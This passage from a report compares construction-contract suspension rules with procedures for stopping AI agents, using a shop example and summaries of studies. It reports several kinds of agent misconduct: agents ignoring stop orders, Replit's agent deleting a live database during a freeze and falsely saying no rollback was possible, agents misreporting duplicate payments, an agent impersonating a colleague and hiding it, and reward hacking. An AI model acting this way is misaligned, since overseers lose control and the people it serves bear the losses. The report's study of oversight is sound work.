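The rule nearly matched a full restart on quality, with a gap that could be due to chance, and it wasted 14.6 times fewer steps. However, runs that followed the rule used more computing, about 137,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) against 117,000 for a restart, including the tokens used for checking and scoring.

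The figure of 14.6 depends a good deal on when the changes arrived. Each change came immediately after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action and contradicted that action, so the rule usually had only one step to undo, while a restart discarded all the earlier work. Zhai and colleagues also varied the timing, using a scripted stand-in for the model. When the change came about 90% of the way through, the rule wasted 1.28 steps and a restart wasted 6.67, a ratio of about five. When the change came after every hard-to-undo action had gone through, the rule still wasted fewer steps than a restart, but the ratio fell below four.

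The runs most relevant to stopping an agent are those in which the user withdrew a requirement. In those runs, a restart scored 3.46 and the rule scored 2.94. The rule also did poorly with a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, averaging 2.07 against 2.08 for ignoring the change. Zhai and colleagues say their method needs a model that can replan after going back.

The tools in StreamBench were simulated, and the researchers labelled each one with its class in advance. Real tools rarely have such labels, and the right label can depend on another company's goodwill.

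### Undoing effects in the outside world

Few researchers have worked on undoing what an agent has done. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information from one job to the next. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it, but only 27 with any way of rolling something back.

Those 27 cover three abilities: reverting a fact in the agent's own memory, compensating for a half-finished series of steps, and undoing an effect in the outside world, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues judge the last to be the rarest, although it matters most to the person who has to pay. They add that two widely used tests of agents, AppWorld and τ-bench, check whether an action was correct but not whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong one.

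The survey suggests that someone who stops an agent today is unlikely to find a ready-made tool for reversing its outside effects, and will have to work from whatever record exists. The harness should therefore save the details needed for a reversal, such as the booking number and the refund deadline, when the agent acts. A count of research papers doesn't measure how much people can undo in practice, however, because common remedies such as shop refunds don't need a research paper.

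### A change of wholesaler, stopped after four steps

The shop example shows how the four classes affect the choice after a stop. Suppose this time the shopkeeper stops the agent after four of its six steps, and the new wholesaler wants a larger deposit, which it will count towards the first delivery.

| Step | Class | Done? | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the stock levels | Read-only | Yes | Nothing |
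| 2. Create a new order table in the shop's database | Reversible | Yes | Deleting the table |
| 3. Cancel the old wholesaler | Compensable | Yes | A $200 reinstatement fee |
| 4. Pay the new wholesaler a $3,000 non-refundable deposit | Irreversible | Yes | Impossible |
| 5. Email the customers about the change | Compensable | No | A second email, once sent |
| 6. Switch the website to the new order table | Reversible | No | Switching it back |

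If the shopkeeper freezes everything, neither wholesaler restocks the shop. The old one has closed her account, and the new one has her money but receives no orders because the website still uses the old order table. This happens even though every step the agent took worked.

Going back costs her $3,200: $200 for reinstatement, which is compensation in the formula, and the lost $3,000 deposit, which is abandoned work. Under the rule, she returns to just before step 3, so the new table stays in the database, where it does no harm because nothing uses it.

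If she finishes, the last two steps take a few minutes, and the deposit pays for goods she can sell. Finishing is by far the cheapest choice if she has little preference between the wholesalers. If the new one would cost her $400 a month more, she would recover the cost of going back after eight months. She may do even better by switching the website over, using up the deposit on stock, and then paying $200 to return to the old wholesaler, if it will take her back. In that case she should skip step 5, because customers don't need to know about a change that will last only one delivery.

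Her reason for stopping also matters. If she has just learned that the new wholesaler is a fraud, the deposit is lost either way, and finishing would send him her customers' orders. The agent can't learn this from a plain "stop", so she should decide whether it finishes or undoes the work.

Freezing also does little harm if somebody makes a decision soon. Suppose the stock levels from step 1 show ten days of goods on the shelves, and either wholesaler needs three days to deliver. The shopkeeper then has a week to choose without running out of stock. This favours halting at once, as long as the harness shows her the deadline. She could run out if she assumes that the stopped agent has left everything as it was and goes on holiday without placing an order.

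Undoing the work costs nothing if the stop comes after step 2, $200 after step 3 and $3,200 after step 4.

### Interrupting an agent on the web

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle changed instructions by interrupting six models while they worked on 165 web tasks. The tasks involved imitations of real websites, including a forum, an online shop and a map. By default, a message arrived 60% of the way through the agent's expected run. The message added a requirement, corrected a mistake in the original request (a revision) or dropped an unnecessary detail (a retraction).

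After an addition, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about 50% of the tasks within ten further actions and 55% within thirty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 44% and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 38%. The three models with downloadable weights, DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3, ended between 23% and 30%. Most successes came within about ten actions of the message, so an agent that hadn't completed the task by then rarely did.

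After a revision, Opus again scored above 50%, while agents that never received the correction scored close to zero. Receiving a retraction made less difference, since many agents could complete the task without being told that a detail no longer mattered.

Interruptions increased the agents' thinking more than their actions. After an addition, the average number of actions changed by less than one for every model, but Haiku wrote about 1,700 more tokens per task and Opus about 140 more. For most models, the largest increases came on tasks they failed both with and without the message, which suggests that the extra effort often went into unsuccessful replanning.

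Agents typically failed by accepting the new instruction and then acting on old information. In one task, the agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the trip started at Randyland. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the map's "From" box and reported times for the wrong journey. In the successful run, it changed the starting point and recalculated the route before answering. An agent that makes the same mistake after a stop might agree that an order is cancelled but leave it in the basket.

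These results are limited evidence about stopping, because none of the interruptions told the agent to abandon the job. The messages supplied information the agent needed, which is why Opus did better with three of them (42%) than with one (21%) in a separate test. The main comparison was with agents that never got the message, so the study doesn't show how much better the interrupted agents would have done with complete instructions from the start. The models also date from 2025.

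### Coding agents whose work changes under them

In *SWE-Shift* (October 2026), Huang, Li and colleagues used much stronger models and made a fairer comparison. They let a coding agent work for a while, saved everything and continued twice from that point, once with nothing changed and once with a change relevant to the task, such as a colleague's edit, a new goal or an effect on an outside system.

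All 17 systems did worse after a change. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67% of the undisturbed continuations and 25% of the disturbed ones, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 62% to 18%. An agent succeeded only if it passed every check, including checks that it had preserved other people's valid work. This strict standard lowers the absolute rates, but the undisturbed continuations also had to pass every check that applied to them.

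Changes involving outside effects were especially hard. On the study's main score, which normally requires success in both continuations, 13 of the 17 systems got zero on these tasks, and the best, GPT-6 Astra, got 22%. GPT-6 Astra's overall score was also 20 percentage points lower when the change came in the last third of the scheduled positions than in the first third, although a few weaker systems did slightly better with late changes.

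One of their cases closely resembles tidying up after a stop. While GPT-5.6 Sol was working on Astropy, the astronomy library, a cancellation arrived after an outside effect had already happened. The agent successfully compensated for the effect, but the run failed the check that it had preserved the files in the workspace. An operator who checked only the compensation would have thought the tidy-up had worked.

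Agents did better when they saw less of the old conversation. Huang and colleagues notified five systems of the change and showed them the current state, then removed the dialogue from before the change. Together these steps raised the main score by six to nine points, and in four of the systems removing the old dialogue helped most. Even then, no system scored above 18%. Raising the token limit beyond four times the standard helped little.

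Chowdhury (2026), in *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision*, found a larger effect in a different simulated environment. When GPT-5 resumed a changed task with its whole message history, it passed 11% of the time, no better than after a restart. With only a short statement of what was done and what remained, it passed 52% of the time. Both results support Yu and colleagues' rule for rollbacks, that an agent should drop its old beliefs about the current state. If the shopkeeper lets her agent resume after a stop, she should probably give it a fresh summary that somebody has checked, instead of the old conversation.

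Chowdhury's main experiments also suggest that the model should identify what kind of change the user wants, and the harness should work out the consequences using fixed rules. Suppose an agent has searched for hotels, then filtered them by location and then by rating. If the user now wants to be near the airport, the location filter is out of date, and so is the rating filter that used its results. A model that judged each step separately could wrongly keep the rating filter because the required rating hadn't changed. On a set of travel tasks, GPT-4o achieved only 44% of the possible savings when it judged each step. When it only identified the kind of change and fixed rules did the rest, it achieved 90% with natural wording.

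When the labels were correct, this method made the revised travel tasks 43% cheaper on average than restarting. Chowdhury warns that the method fails for actions whose effects remain after the agent discards the result, and for plans that change while a tool call is still running. Both conditions apply when the shopkeeper presses stop while a payment is in progress.

### Asking an agent to stop

In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) tested how agents respond to an order to stop altogether, rather than to a change in their instructions. The agents were checking a server's health with harmless read-only commands when they received a notice to issue no further commands and report what they had done.

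GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both old models by now, did not stop in any of 40 trials. After the notice to stop, they ran about two and a half more commands on average, which was most of the remaining job. In half the trials the notice appeared in a command's output, and the models never mentioned it. In the other half it arrived as a message in the conversation, and the models always acknowledged it, but usually after finishing the work they had been told to abandon. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials, even though the notice was in a command's output.

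A further experiment compared asking six models to stop with having the harness stop them. When the choice was left to the models, they stopped in 28 of 120 trials (23%). Gemini stopped in all 20 of its trials, and the other five models, including the more recent Claude Sonnet 5, each stopped in at most five of 20. When the harness checked for the notice and ended the loop itself, the agent stopped in all 120 trials. In 60 trials without a notice, the harness never stopped the agent by mistake.

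Developers train models to distrust instructions that appear in the output of tools, because attackers hide commands there. A model may therefore be right to ignore an unexpected stop notice in a log file. But this training doesn't explain the trials in which the stop order arrived in the conversation and the agent finished the job anyway.

Munirathinam's draft standard for such notices allows a stopping agent to complete "only the minimal step needed to leave a safe state". This is a reasonable compromise in principle, and close to what New York allows on an unsafe building site. But the experiments didn't test this rule, because a read-only health check leaves nothing to make safe. The harness that achieved 120 out of 120 also gave the agent no further turn to take such a step. Judging by the 23%, an agent that won't stop when asked is a poor choice to decide what the minimal step is.

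### The Replit database

In the best-known accident of this kind, an AI agent deleted a live database despite an order not to change anything. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent. According to Fortune (2025), he had put the project under a "code and action freeze", roughly a suspension order for software. The deleted data included records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

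When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had run unauthorized commands and had panicked when a query returned nothing. It called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part". In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the agent had told him a rollback was "impossible in this case" because it had destroyed every version of the database. He then found that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work". Fortune reports that he recovered the data manually, which probably means he ran the rollback himself.

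Lemkin could have checked the agent's claim sooner. As The Stack pointed out, Replit had already explained in its quick-start documentation that a rollback reverses database changes as well as edits to the app. The agent's confident statement about its own platform contradicted that documentation. Lemkin later told Fortune that, with what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent's account.

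Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing automatic separation of the development and live databases, improvements to rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Separate databases protect customers' data better than a freeze that depends on the agent obeying it, because the agent can damage the development copy without affecting the live one.

### Checking an agent's account of the damage

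An agent's report can overstate or understate the damage, whether or not the agent apologizes. Lemkin's agent overstated it, and a user who believed the report might have spent weeks rebuilding the records, or overwritten the backup that still held them. Li's agents usually reported success after making a duplicate payment, so a user who believed them would have no reason to ask for the money back.

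Some agents leave the damage out of their reports altogether. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. It never restored the account name. If someone had stopped it and asked what was outstanding, it would probably have mentioned the reply but not the account.

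In 72% of the failed runs studied, the record contradicted the agent's mistake before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the faulty information or change. The sample contained only failures, so it was unlikely to include successful repairs. Still, the results suggest that a person reading the record can often find what the agent overlooked.

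An interrupted job can also look finished in the record. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 runs of one system, a content filter had crashed the coordinating agent and the harness had then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A harness should label such a run "interrupted" and leave the answer blank.

The shopkeeper should therefore treat her agent's account as a list of things to check. If the agent says it paid a deposit, she can look at the bank statement. If it says data is lost, she can read the manual and try restoring a backup to a separate copy. She should save the conversation and the log before rolling anything back. Replit's rollback, for example, also erases the conversation with the agent, which may be the only description of what it was trying to do.

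## Which construction rules carry over to AI agents

After a stop, the shopkeeper has to check the agent's account, watch the deadlines and decide what to tell the wholesalers. The owner of the half-dug basement has a contract that settles many such matters in advance. It requires a written order, restricts work after the stop, makes somebody responsible for the site, limits the wait, and provides for an inspection before the restart and for payment. None of these six rules legally binds an AI agent, because an agent can't be a party to a contract. They apply only by analogy, and some of the analogies are much better than others.

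### Instructions that run out

The best argument for borrowing construction rules is that nobody can write instructions that cover everything. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares contracts with reward functions, the rules that score an AI system's behaviour. A complete contract would specify what each side gets for every action in every situation. Real contracts fall short because the parties can't imagine every event, describing them all would cost too much, and a court can't verify some of the facts. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane wipes out the crop. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle the targets without finishing the race.

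People also leave gaps in contracts on purpose, expecting to renegotiate when they know more or to let a third party decide. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield don't discuss suspension, but a suspension clause fits this pattern. The basement's owner and contractor couldn't predict that a lender would withdraw on a Friday, but they could agree beforehand who may stop the work and what must happen next. The shopkeeper's instruction to change wholesalers didn't cover what should happen to a reservation if she changed her mind, and a rule for interruptions would have filled that gap.

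Human workers fill many gaps in their contracts. Someone paid to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase that her contract doesn't mention, because she knows that law and custom add terms to the contract. She also knows she isn't expected to finish the job if her employer locks her out. A modern language model would probably avoid the vase too, but it is less reliable about leaving a job unfinished when told to stop. In Munirathinam's tests, GPT-4o kept checking the server after an order to stop.

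*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which cites the 2018 paper, looks at contracts between AI agents. It gives the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. An agent could pass a software check of every clause and still book an unusable trip.

Bargaining after a job has begun is also risky. The first contract sets the starting point for any new one, and a party that has already committed itself can lose out, which economists call hold-up. For instance, the old wholesaler could raise its reinstatement fee on learning that the shop has no other supplier. In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), two AI agents played a simple contracting game. An option contract that they could renegotiate failed to protect the side that had invested, although a similar contract had raised investment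 in an experiment with people. A suitably priced option that ruled out renegotiation protected the investment in every game. Real dealings are messier, but the result supports agreeing on a cancellation fee before the agent starts.

### What a contractor has and a halted agent lacks

After a stop, a contractor can stay on site to protect the work. It also has money that a court can seize, and it wants the owner to pay it. A halted AI agent cannot protect the work and may itself be the source of the danger. It also owes nothing, because AI agents have no legal responsibility of their own under existing US law, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026).

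Having to pay the contractor makes the owner think harder before ordering a stop and act faster afterwards. The shopkeeper pays her agent nothing for waiting, but if she stops it, she loses the abandoned work and may owe money to the wholesalers. No contract clause is needed to make her bear those losses. A saved agent can also restart within seconds, so most of the law on standby and remobilization has no counterpart for agents.

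Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge part of this objection. A human agent has its own interests, whereas an AI system and its designer share a goal, at least in principle. They reply that any difference between the stated reward and what people want puts the system and its designer in conflict. This conflict is a good reason to have rules for stopping an agent, but it doesn't make the agent care about a claim for damages.

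The objection is decisive against rules that work by putting a party's money at risk, but much weaker against rules that require information to be passed on or determine who decides. For example, a list of half-changed product codes is just as useful to a shopkeeper who can't sue whoever changed them.

### The stop order

A FIDIC suspension instruction states a date and a cause, and a federal stop-work order describes the work it covers. An agent system needs the same details. A contractor can read them in a letter before stopping work, but an agent that makes a tool call every two seconds has to halt first, and the details can be written down a minute later.

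The scope of a stop is the hardest part to get right. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six frameworks, the ready-made software developers use to build and run agents. None guaranteed that a pause, cancellation or timeout would prevent all further actions. In five, one action could go ahead while the run was waiting for a person to approve another.

The order to stop also has to reach work that the agent has handed to other companies. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a stop that appears to succeed. The operator receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the agent's access token and sees the process exit. But another program will still act on a message the agent had already placed in a queue elsewhere. The paper's system reports one of three results: the old authority can cause nothing more, something is still live, or it is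 unknown whether anything is. A timeout never counts as success. Likewise, the shopkeeper's screen should not show "stopped" while she is still waiting to learn whether a payment went through.

An order can also be too broad. Suppose a stock-counting program serves both the agent and the shop's bookkeeper. Zhu and Wang's method would let the program continue, but only on the bookkeeper's authority. The shopkeeper could also narrow the agent's authority instead of ending it, much as an engineer can suspend part of the works. The agent might still read the catalogue but no longer buy anything.

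An agent can stop without knowing why, but the person who repairs the damage needs to know the reason. The shopkeeper can pick it from a short list once everything has stopped.

### Protective work after the stop

A suspended contractor needs permission for steps like pouring the basement floor, but A201 lets it act without permission in an emergency. The permission rule carries over to AI agents, with a person approving the closing list before the agent starts. The emergency exception does not carry over, because an agent just stopped for misbehaving shouldn't decide what counts as an emergency.

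Some protective steps have to come before the agent's process ends. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Suppose the shopkeeper's agent has set up a program that emails customers to say the shop is closed if the agent doesn't check in for an hour. Killing the agent would eventually trigger the email, so the harness has to disable that program first. If the agent runs a service that can't pause, a trusted replacement must take over before the agent stops. Similarly, a contractor starts the standby pump before switching off the main one. The harness can take these steps only if it has recorded what the agent set up.

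### Who looks after the unfinished job

Under the FIDIC form, the contractor has care of the works until the owner takes them over, so someone is always responsible for dealing with a leak. A halted agent can't take on this duty, so a person or company must. The AI company that runs the model will usually know nothing about the reservation. The obvious choice is the shopkeeper in a small shop, or the manager who deployed the agent in a larger business. The harness should hold that person's name and phone number before the job starts, like the number on a site fence.

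Other companies can't work out from an agent's credentials who is responsible for it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that current technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. Published descriptions of agents would also rarely help a wholesaler with a stalled order find out whom to call. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) reviewed 63 public documents about agent systems and found recovery or rollback clearly present in only two. One clearly gave affected people a way to challenge what an agent had done. The systems may have controls that the documents leave out, and some of the documents were research papers on other subjects.

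### How long a stop may last

The FIDIC form offers the contractor a way out after 84 days plus a further 28, and a federal stop-work order lapses after 90 days. These limits protect a business that can't use its people and machines elsewhere while it waits. A saved agent could be stored for a year at almost no cost, but the shop's hold with the new wholesaler lasts only 48 hours, and the wholesaler's prices may change next week. An agent system therefore needs a time limit because outside deadlines can pass while the agent is stopped, and the earliest of them should set the limit.

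What happens when the time limit passes also has to change for agents. When the Air Force let its stop-work order lapse, Wolverine was right to go back to work. But an agent that resumed by default would be using old prices and instructions, and the original fault might still be present. If nobody decides in time, the job should end and the agent should lose its access.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes rules for people who let software act in their online accounts. Under these rules, revoking that permission would invalidate the software's credentials and stop automated steps that have not yet run. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that stopping a request the agent has already submitted also requires the cooperation of the service carrying it out.

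### The record and the restart

Before work resumes under the FIDIC form, the engineer and the contractor examine the site together. Each has money at stake and therefore a reason to notice what the other would rather overlook. An agent has no such stake, and its account may be wrong, so the two wholesalers would be better partners for a joint inspection. Each has its own record of what the shop ordered, cancelled or promised, and could point out a promise that the harness failed to log.

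Payment systems can supply some of this evidence. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records what each participant in a transaction saw, according to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). The protocol doesn't help a user whose agent has bought something without approval.

An AI agent might resume stopped work because someone without authority told it to, which a site contractor is unlikely to do. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested six models as assistants in a simulated team chat. One person asked the assistant to do something later and then cancelled the request. A colleague with no authority over the request then told the assistant to go ahead. Five of the models followed the colleague's instruction in 67% to 100% of runs, and the sixth, gpt-6.1-sol, did so in 8%. A written policy on who may cancel a request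 cut the rate for one model from 72% to 11%, but two others stayed at around 90%.

The harness should accept an order to restart only from the person responsible for the job, whatever the model reads in its messages. A ledger of the agent's commitments would also help. gpt-6-luna handled 83% of cases correctly when it had the written policy and kept its own ledger, compared with 49% when it had only the policy.

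### Payment by whoever orders the stop

Of the six rules, the one on payment carries over least well, because nobody needs compensation for the agent's waiting. In the six-step version of the shop job, going back after the fourth step cost the shopkeeper $3,200, all of which went to the two wholesalers.

The reasoning behind the owner-pays rule does apply when one party stops the agent and another bears the loss. If an AI company shuts down a model for its own convenience, its users may have to pay for thousands of broken bookings. The rule would make the company bear some of that cost, unless the user's misuse had led to the shutdown. AI companies would understandably refuse open-ended liability for their customers' dealings, but a service contract could promise a fixed credit for each interrupted job. The contract should exempt emergency shutdowns, because much of the harm from a dangerous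 model would fall on outsiders, and the company should not have to weigh their safety against the cost of the credits.

### Debts to the wholesalers

Stopping the agent does not cancel what the shopkeeper owes other people. Wei and colleagues use a similar rule for an assistant's promises. Only the person owed a promise, or someone authorized by that person or by the operator's policy, may release the assistant from it.

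The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that 49 US states have adopted, applies directly to software agents. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, as published on the Massachusetts General Court's website, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A program and a person can also form one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that a shopping agent can probably bind its user. Stopping the agent after it has completed a purchase doesn't undo the purchase.

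Section 14 covers how contracts are made and has no rule for stopping an agent partway. Ordinary contract law fills part of the gap. The shopkeeper can generally withdraw an offer the agent has sent, but her withdrawal has to reach the wholesaler before the wholesaler accepts. If the wholesaler accepts ten minutes after she presses stop, without having heard from her, she may have a new contract. Whether the email about the reservation was an offer, an acceptance or neither depends on its wording.

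The Future of Privacy Forum adds that UETA lets individuals avoid a transaction if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error. This probably won't help the shopkeeper, because the provision (section 10) covers a person's mistake in dealing with the other side's software, and a change of mind is not a mistake.

A message that leaves a queue after the stop raises a harder question. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) contains the usual American rules for human agents and the principals they act for. An agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes that the principal wants it to act. It has apparent authority if something the principal said or did leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent is authorized. Under section 3.11, ending actual authority doesn't by itself end apparent authority, which lasts until the outsider's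 belief is no longer reasonable. If the shop dismisses a human buyer on Monday without telling anyone, and the buyer orders lamps from a regular supplier on Tuesday, the shop will probably have to pay.

Section 3.11 applies to AI agents only by analogy, because section 1.01 defines an agent as a person. Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency law, writes that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus on this. But the analogy is close, because the rule protects an outsider who can't see that the authority has ended. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that managing apparent authority is the principal's job, which shifts the risk away from the outsider. The shopkeeper can limit her risk by promptly telling both wholesalers that the agent no longer acts for her.

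Section 2.05 of the Restatement also bears on the 48-hour reservation. A person can be liable if she knows that an outsider believes a deal is on her account and may act on that belief, and she doesn't take reasonable steps to correct it. A shopkeeper who found the reservation in the log and kept quiet while the wholesaler turned away another buyer would be in a weak position, even if this rule too applied only by analogy.

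No ruling or statute from 2025 or 2026 appears to settle what happens to a stopped agent's unfinished dealings. The nearest American appeal decision is Amazon v. Perplexity, from August 2026. Amazon had won an injunction under anti-hacking laws against Perplexity, whose browser has an assistant that can shop on Amazon for users. The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction because the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers, with the assistant as a tool. This may encourage courts to hold users responsible for what their agents do. But according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the ruling is limited to computer access and leaves open other claims, such as those in contract and tort. The law firm ZwillGen quotes the court as finding "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents.

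English law also looks to the people and companies behind an agent when assigning responsibility. Browne Jacobson's *The impact of agentic AI on English contract law* attributes contracts made through an AI agent to whoever deploys it, but warns that this reasoning is harder to sustain as agents become more autonomous. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, whose legal statements are influential but not binding, published its final statement on AI harms in August 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the taskforce expects existing contract and tort law to govern most cases.

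New legislation doesn't look imminent. Forkast's *What is agent compliance* found no country with a single comprehensive statute on AI agents as of 2026. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafted UETA, announced seven new committees in its *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)*, but none will deal with electronic agents.

### A stop procedure for the shop

In the original shop example, with the 48-hour reservation and no deposit, the shopkeeper and her harness could use the following procedure.

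| Step | Who | Borrowed or new |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before the job, name the person responsible and approve a closing list | Shopkeeper | Borrowed from care of the works and the rules on safety work |
| 2. At the stop, block new tool calls, disable anything that reacts to the agent's silence, then end the agent and its programs while still listening for replies | Harness | New |
| 3. Log the time and scope, then ask for the cause | Harness | Borrowed from the suspension order, but written after the halt |
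| 4. Ask the new wholesaler to wait, and ask both wholesalers to act only on messages from the shopkeeper | Harness, using a prepared message | Borrowed from agency law |
| 5. Save the log, the conversation and the product codes, and mark each action "done", "not done" or "unknown" | Harness | Borrowed from the condition record; the "unknown" label is new |
| 6. Compare the record with the bank statement and both wholesalers' records | Shopkeeper | Borrowed from the joint inspection, with the wholesalers in the contractor's place |
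| 7. Decide whether to finish or go back, at least 12 hours before the reservation lapses | Shopkeeper | The limit is borrowed; tying it to an outside deadline is new |
| 8. Restart only on the shopkeeper's order and from a checked summary; if she gives none in time, end the job and the agent's access | Harness | The order to resume is borrowed; ending the job by default is new |
| 9. Settle with the wholesalers, and claim from the agent's supplier if it was at fault and the contract allows a claim | Shopkeeper | New, since a building owner would be paying the contractor |

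If the agent's email has already created a contract, using the message in step 4 to tell the new wholesaler that the order is cancelled could be a breach, like the termination letter in Gould's case. A safer message would be: "We have paused the software that contacted you. Please keep the goods reserved for the agreed 48 hours. I will write to you myself before then, and until I do, please don't act on any other message from us." The message requests only time the wholesaler has already offered, and after reading it, the wholesaler could hardly claim to believe that the agent still had authority to buy.
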